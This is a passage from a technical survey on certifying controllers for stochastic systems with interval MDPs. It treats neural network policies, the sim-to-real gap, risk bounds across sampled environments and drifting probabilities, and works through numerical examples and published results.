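These methods construct a new policy, so the input it applies in each region is known. An already trained neural network may give a different output at every point. To certify it, the engineer has to bound its outputs over each region, for example by passing intervals through its layers, and then compute intervals that contain the transition probabilities for every state in the region and every input within those bounds.

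Suppose a network always steers the corridor robot towards the middle of the next region. From a point x in the region between 0 and 1, the robot drives 1.5 − x metres, so its true probability of reaching the next region is 0.988 from every starting point. If the certification uses only the fact that commands lie between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the lower bound must allow for a command of 0.5 from the starting point 0, which reduces it to 0.006. With regions a tenth as long, the commands in each region vary by only 0.1 metres, and the lower bound rises to 0.976.

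Another option is to treat the network as part of the unknown system. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constants L_X for the state and L_U for the input, and the network has a constant L_π, the combined system has the constant

L_X + L_U · L_π.

With L_X = L_U = 1 and L_π = 5, the balls are six times as wide as with a fixed input. To return them to their original size, the starting cells must be one-sixth as wide in every direction, so a system with two variables needs 36 times as many cells and one with four needs 1,296 times as many.

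In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead assign each action of the interval MDP a set of inputs, and compute intervals that hold for every input in the set and every point in the region. The policy thus specifies a set of permitted inputs for each region. Their theorem guarantees the certified probability for any memoryless controller that always chooses inputs from the permitted sets. A neural network qualifies if its output bounds lie within these sets, or if a program replaces each forbidden output with a permitted one.

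An optimiser uses this freedom to save energy. While the system runs, it predicts a few steps ahead and picks the permitted input with the lowest expected cost. The optimiser can use a rough model of the dynamics without invalidating the certificate, because the guarantee depends only on the sets of permitted inputs. The table shows certified probabilities and average costs over 100 simulated runs. The radius is the largest permitted deviation from the central input, with separate values for the car's steering and speed.

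| System | Radius | Certified probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 0.991 | 193 |
| Mountain car | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91 |
| Mountain car | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92 |
| Steered car | 0 and 0 | 0.997 | 1,771 |
| Steered car | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,730 |
| Steered car | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909 |

Allowing a small set of inputs around each sampled one halves the mountain car's cost and barely lowers its certificate. When the sets exceed a certain radius, the certificate drops sharply, because it must hold for the worst input in each set as well as the worst probabilities. Riccardi and colleagues compute their intervals from known dynamics. With learned dynamics, each ball would also have to grow by L_U times the largest distance between the sampled input and a permitted one.

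Direct testing still usually takes far less work than building an abstraction when there is a single finished controller and the requirement has a step limit. But testing certifies the controller only for the starting conditions in the test, whereas an abstraction gives a bound for every region where the system might start.

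## What does the certificate cover when the deployment environment differs from the sampled one?

The intervals describe the system that produced the samples, so if that system was a simulator, the certificate applies to the simulator. More simulation narrows the intervals around the simulator's probabilities, but the deployment environment's probabilities may still lie outside them.

Suppose the engineer collected the running example's data in a simulator. On the real floor, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.54, hits the hazard with probability 0.16 and returns to s0 with probability 0.30, so its satisfaction probability is 0.54/0.70, or 0.771. The Hoeffding intervals from 1,000 simulated samples have an upper limit of 0.149 for the hazard and a lower limit of 0.551 for the goal. Both real probabilities are just outside these intervals, and the certificate of 0.787 is slightly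 too high. The table assumes that the observed frequencies match the simulator's probabilities.

| Simulated samples | Interval for the hazard | Certificate | Certificate with intervals widened by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 0.255 | 0.636 | 0.550 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 to 0.149 | 0.787 | 0.702 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 to 0.105 | 0.850 | 0.764 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.771 |

The certificate from 100 samples holds for the real robot only because the sampling error happened to make the intervals wide enough. With 100,000 samples, the certificate is too high by 0.079.

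### Widening the intervals

Suppose the engineer knows a number b such that no real transition probability differs from the simulated one by more than b. If an interval [L, U] contains the simulated probability, then [L − b, U + b], cut off at 0 and 1, contains the real one. The real MDP therefore belongs to the widened interval MDP whenever the simulated one belongs to the original, so a certificate computed on the widened interval MDP holds for the real robot with the same confidence. If b is an estimate, the probability that it is too small must be subtracted from that confidence.

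In the example, b = 0.06 is just enough. The widened certificates in the last column are all valid, and they approach 0.771 as the simulated data grow. If the designers require 0.8, no amount of simulation can certify the policy. They need a more accurate simulator, a tighter bound on its errors, or samples from the real robot.

Long runs magnify the mismatch, just as they magnify sampling error. In the slow version of the example, the robot returns to s0 with probability 0.98 and the simulated value is 0.9. With a mismatch of 0.01, the goal probability could fall from 0.018 to 0.008 while the hazard probability rises from 0.002 to 0.012, so the certificate drops to 0.4 even with unlimited simulation. A relative bound can be much more useful here. If the real goal and hazard probabilities are within 10 percent of the simulated ones, the certificate is 0.0162/0.0184, or about 0.88.

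An absolute bound can also reduce lower bounds on transition probabilities to zero, which makes the model unstable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues. The patrolling robot that moved to its charging station in 48 of 1,000 trials had a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 0.033. Widening the interval by 0.06 reduces this to 0, and the certified probability of visiting the station infinitely often falls from 1 to 0. The engineer can restore it by showing that the real robot can make this move, but observing the move in the simulator is no longer sufficient proof.

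If the simulator leaves out a hazard, the engineer has to add the missing transition with upper bound b. The added transition has the same effect as one that the data cannot rule out, so a certificate for avoiding the hazard can be useful only if the requirement has a step limit.

### Where a bound on the mismatch can come from

Real tests can supply the bound, but they help only when the engineer has reason to believe that the mismatch at the tested state-action pair limits the mismatch elsewhere. They don't improve the interval for the tested pair itself. Suppose 100 real trials of the robot's action give an interval of 0.01 to 0.31 for its hazard probability. Any bound b that follows from these trials must allow for every value in that interval, so the widened interval is at least as wide as the one from the real trials alone.

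Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use hardware tests to find a bound on the mismatch between simulation and hardware that holds with some minimum probability. They add this bound to the nominal model, then design and verify the controller in simulation. The method requires no hardware tests beyond those used to find the bound. They demonstrate it on a quadruped and on the Robotarium, a robotics test platform.

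A bound that varies with the state and the control input can be tighter than a constant one. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, fit such a bound to the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed random simulator. They sample states on a fine grid, run the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and input, and use Lipschitz constants to cover the points in between. An earlier controller, whose bound ignored the simulator's randomness, steered a small wheeled robot into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

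The stated 95.95 percent guarantee covers the robot's expected path, not each individual run. The proof also bounds the estimation error for each state-input pair separately, without dividing the error probability among all the sampled pairs. The simulated runs are better evidence, since zero collisions in 1,000 runs puts the collision rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to one starting point in the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

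Their bound is a distance rather than a difference in probability, so an abstraction of a continuous system can use it directly by enlarging the ball around each sampled next state. In the corridor example, suppose the real floor can shift the robot's landing point by up to 0.1 metres. If the robot aims at the middle of the next region, its certified probability of landing in that region falls from 0.988 to 0.954.

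### Other assumptions that can fail

A mismatch bound corrects only the transition probabilities. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards, and all four can affect a certificate. For example, if a badly calibrated sensor reports the wrong cell, the policy picks its action for the wrong state. If the engineer can show that the probability of this error is at most 2 percent at each step, regardless of the history, they can model it by letting nature pick the action with that probability.

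**The state must contain everything from the past that affects the next step.** Suppose a robot picks up objects and may try each one twice. One object in ten is greasy and slips every time, while the others never slip. An engineer who samples single attempts, each with a new object, finds a slip probability of 0.1. If the model treats the two attempts as independent, it gives a success probability of 0.99, but the true probability is 0.90. The engineer can fix this by including the number of failed attempts in the state and sampling second attempts after real first failures. In those samples, the second attempt never succeeds.

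The samples must be independent. If a simulator reuses random seeds, 1,000 trials may contain only 100 different ones, each repeated ten times. The correct certificate for the running example is then 0.636 instead of 0.787. Missing records can be worse. If the robot's logger loses the last second before every collision, all 100 hazard transitions disappear from the data, and the remaining 900 samples give a certificate of 0.923, which is above the true value of 0.857. Intervals computed for a preset sample size also lose their guarantee if the engineer stops sampling when the result looks good, as Kueffner and colleagues explain.

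**The labels must match what the designers intend.** Model checking takes the goal and hazard regions as given. If 5 percent of the robot's arrivals in the goal region leave the parcel out of the customer's reach, a certificate of 0.787 guarantees only a 0.748 probability of a useful delivery. More transition data cannot reveal this error, because it lies in the goal label rather than the transitions.

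The certificate covers only transition probabilities that stay within the intervals. Wear, weather and software updates can all change these probabilities during deployment. The certificate covers changes within the intervals because the model allows a new distribution at every visit to a state.

### Environments that vary between deployments

Suppose a company installs the robot in many warehouses. In nine out of ten, the hazard has probability 0.05 and the satisfaction probability is 0.929. In the tenth, the hazard has probability 0.55, the goal has probability 0.15, and the satisfaction probability is only 0.21. The average over all warehouses is still 0.857, but a customer can infer little from it about their own warehouse.

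Pooling the data can even give a false bound on the average. Suppose the engineer tests the robot 1,000 times in each of ten randomly chosen warehouses. With probability 0.35, none of the ten is bad. The calculation then typically gives a certificate of 0.906, because it treats the 10,000 trials as independent samples when they come from only ten warehouses.

An uncertain parametric MDP models this situation. Each deployment draws a parameter, such as wind strength, from an unknown distribution. The parameter determines all the transition probabilities and stays fixed during the deployment. By contrast, each satellite channel in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* had one fixed, unknown reliability. The goal is now to find a performance level v and a bound on the risk, which is the probability that a new environment is one where the policy satisfies its specification with probability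 below v.

If the certifier can compute the policy's exact value in each sampled environment, the argument is short. Take N random environments and let v be the lowest of the N values. For any level that a new environment misses with probability more than ε, the chance that all N samples reach it is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most

1 − δ^(1/N).

For N = 300 and δ = 0.01, the risk bound is 1.5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 459 environments, the same number as the exit test with p_min = 0.01, because both calculations use the probability that N samples all miss an event of a given probability. The number needed doesn't depend on the number of states or on the distribution of the parameter. Collecting that many environments can still be hard if each one is a day of weather.

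### One policy for many known environments

In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) look for one policy that does well in all the sampled environments. They assume the transition probabilities of every sampled environment are known exactly, so the only uncertainty is about unsampled environments.

A simple approach merges the environments into one interval MDP, where each transition's interval runs from its lowest to its highest sampled probability. As with the sepsis simulator, the merged model then allows combinations of the worst features of different environments. Rickard and colleagues instead adjust the policy step by step to improve its value in whichever sampled environment is currently worst.

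The policies may choose actions at random, which can help when the environment is unknown. Suppose a robot gets one attempt at leaving a room with two doors, and a different door is locked in each of two environments. A policy that always picks the same door never succeeds in one environment, while tossing a coin succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. If the robot gets a second attempt, a policy that remembers which door was locked always gets it out.

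The methods were tested on several benchmarks with 200 sampled environments and 99.999 percent confidence. The table shows the results for a drone in three kinds of wind. The observed risk is the share of new environments in which the policy's performance fell below the certified value.

| Wind | Certified value, merged intervals | Risk bound | Certified value, direct search | Risk bound | Observed risk |
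|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.065 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| Mostly along one axis | 0.012 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.440 | 0.068 |
| Mostly along another axis | 0.050 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.163 | 0.095 |

The direct search found much better policies but took up to 26 hours, compared with about four minutes for the merged intervals. The risk bounds of 1 for the merged intervals give no information. They arise because Rickard and colleagues use the same environments to choose the policy and to certify it, and the bound gets weaker as more samples influence the choice. Certifying the policy on fresh environments avoids this weakening. If the engineer uses the lowest value among 200 new environments as the guarantee, the formula above bounds the risk at 0.056 with the same confidence, regardless of how they found the policy.

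Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with one that computes a separate policy for each environment. That method guaranteed a higher success probability, with a risk of at most 0.056, but the controller has to know the environment's parameter before it starts. When they computed a policy for one random environment and used it in another, the drone's success probability fell below the guaranteed level in 75 to 80 percent of cases.

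### Environments known only from samples

In practice, the certifier has to learn each sampled environment from data too. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker handle this case in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* by dividing the sampled environments into a training set, which they use to find a policy, and a verification set. For each environment in the verification set, they learn an interval MDP and compute the policy's worst-case value, and they use the lowest of these values as the certified level.

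The certificate's confidence level must account for two sources of error. The interval MDP learned for each environment may not contain the true transition probabilities, because it is estimated from finitely many transitions. The sample of environments may also include too few difficult ones. More runs in the same environments reduce only the first error, so reducing the second requires sampling more environments.

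With 300 environments and an error probability of 0.0001 for each interval MDP, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 3 percent, more than the 1 percent the researchers allow in total. Their theorem therefore lets a few of the lower bounds be wrong. If at most m are wrong, at most m of the 300 true values can lie below the certified level. The chance that more than m are wrong is small, and the risk bound ε satisfies

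Pr(at most m of the N environments fall below, if the risk is ε) = δ − Pr(more than m bounds are wrong).

For these numbers, the risk bound is 0.022 with m = 1 and 0.028 with m = 2, and the latter roughly matches the published 0.027. If the error probability for each interval MDP were reduced to 1 in 60,000, all 300 would be correct with probability 99.5 percent, and the risk bound would fall to 0.0175. For the drone model, Hoeffding intervals would become only about 4 percent wider.

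The table shows results for five benchmarks with 300 verification environments, up to a million runs in each, and 99 percent overall confidence. The observed risk is an estimate from 1,000 new environments.

| Benchmark | Worst true value in the sample | Certified value | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success probability | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft, success probability | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
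| Vehicle, success probability | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Chain, expected steps (fewer is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

With 99 percent confidence, the drone's success probability is at least 0.71 in at least 97.3 percent of new environments. A single flight in a new environment therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.71, or 0.69. The observed risks are close to 1/301, the average risk of falling below the lowest of 300 exact values. The 2.7 percent bound on the risk is several times higher because it also has to hold for unlucky samples.

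The certified values are close to the true ones partly because the researchers had a million flights on each of 300 days and pooled samples across transitions with the same parameters. Collecting that much data is feasible only in a simulator. They also used the corrected Wilson interval, which, unlike Clopper-Pearson, does not guarantee its nominal coverage.

A certifier can ignore the worst few environments to get a higher certified value at a higher risk. Discarding the ten lowest values raised the risk bound to 0.075, while the observed risk ranged from 0.026 to 0.057 on these benchmarks. The certificate also works for policies from any training method. On the vehicle benchmark, the policy trained by reinforcement learning had a certified value of only 0.0002. On the chain benchmark, the policy trained by reinforcement learning needed 127 steps in the worst environment, compared with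 485 for the policy from merged intervals.

The lower bound for each environment can come from testing the policy directly instead of building an interval MDP. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy in each environment and apply a Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of successes. On a grid where the robot crosses one of two slippery bridges, this gave consistently tighter guarantees than interval MDPs from the same number of environments and runs. The difference was larger on a bigger grid, because interval MDPs must divide the confidence budget among more transitions. The method also works with continuous states. Like other direct tests, it cannot certify requirements that have no step limit, such as "never enter the hazard".

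All these risk bounds require new environments to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the engineer samples only summer days, the bounds don't cover winter. They are easy to adjust for a limited shift. If no kind of environment becomes more than twice as likely, the bound doubles, from 0.027 to 0.054 for the drone. Schnitzer and colleagues leave shifts between simulation and reality to future work.

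### Probabilities that change over time

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* studies an environment whose probabilities may change while the agent is still learning. It gives each transition a prior interval and a range of strengths, which express how many samples the prior is worth. Suppose the interval has the end points L and U, and k of N new samples show the transition. Each end point then moves to a weighted average, so the new lower end is

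(nL + k) / (n + N),

and the new upper end has U in place of L. The strength n is at the top of its range if the data agree with the prior and at the bottom if they conflict. The rule comes from Walter and Augustin (2009), and it is Bayesian in the sense that new data update a prior instead of defining the interval alone.

In the experiments, each interval starts at almost [0, 1] with strengths from 5 to 10. This amounts to adding ten imaginary trials and allowing any outcome for each. With the running example's 1,000 samples, the hazard interval is 0.099 to 0.109 and the worst-case value is 0.845, compared with 0.787 for Hoeffding intervals.

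The narrower intervals lack the PAC guarantee. Ten imaginary trials soon become negligible compared with the random variation in the data. For the running example, the worst-case value exceeds the true value in about 18 percent of data sets with 1,000 samples, and in about 46 percent with 100,000. The researchers also report that the computed value was too optimistic in some cases in their experiments.

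The intervals can recover when the environment changes if the engineer limits their strength. Suppose the hazard interval is 0.09 to 0.11, with strengths capped at 20 to 30, and worn wheels then cause 10 collisions in 20 trials. If each end uses whichever strength gives the more cautious result, the new interval is 0.254 to 0.305. It has moved towards the new frequency of 0.5 and more than doubled in width. Without a cap, the strengths after 1,000 earlier trials would be 1,005 to 1,010, and the interval would only move to about 0.107 to 0.117.

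The paper's definition differs slightly because a conflict at any next state changes the strength for all next states. With only two next states, both ends of the interval therefore always use the same strength, so the interval can move but not widen. The ability to adapt then comes entirely from the cap.

The researchers tested this on a chain of 30 states. One action advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, another has these probabilities reversed, and a third advances with probability 0.5. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, they swapped the transition probabilities, so the opposite action became the best. They compared the method with point estimates and with the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2, giving both a similar limit on the weight of old data. Only the updating intervals led to the optimal policy before and after the change, and lower limits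 made them adapt faster. The agent also had to take some random actions, because if it always repeated the action it believed was best, it might never discover that another had improved. The set of possible transitions was known and did not change.

The researchers left Hoeffding intervals out of this experiment because their guarantee requires samples from a fixed distribution. If the distribution changes, they still bound the average probability over the sampling period, but that average may be far from the current probability.

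A guarantee is possible if the engineer can bound how fast the probabilities change. If none of them moves by more than 0.00001 per trial, the average over the last n trials differs from the next trial's probability by at most 0.00001 · (n + 1)/2, and the engineer can widen the Hoeffding intervals by this amount. A larger n reduces the sampling error but increases the allowance for drift. For the robot, the best choice is the last 2,900 or so trials, which gives a half-width of 0.043 and a certificate of 0.795. The certificate also has to allow for changes after sampling ends, so covering the next 1,000 trials lowers it to 0.781.
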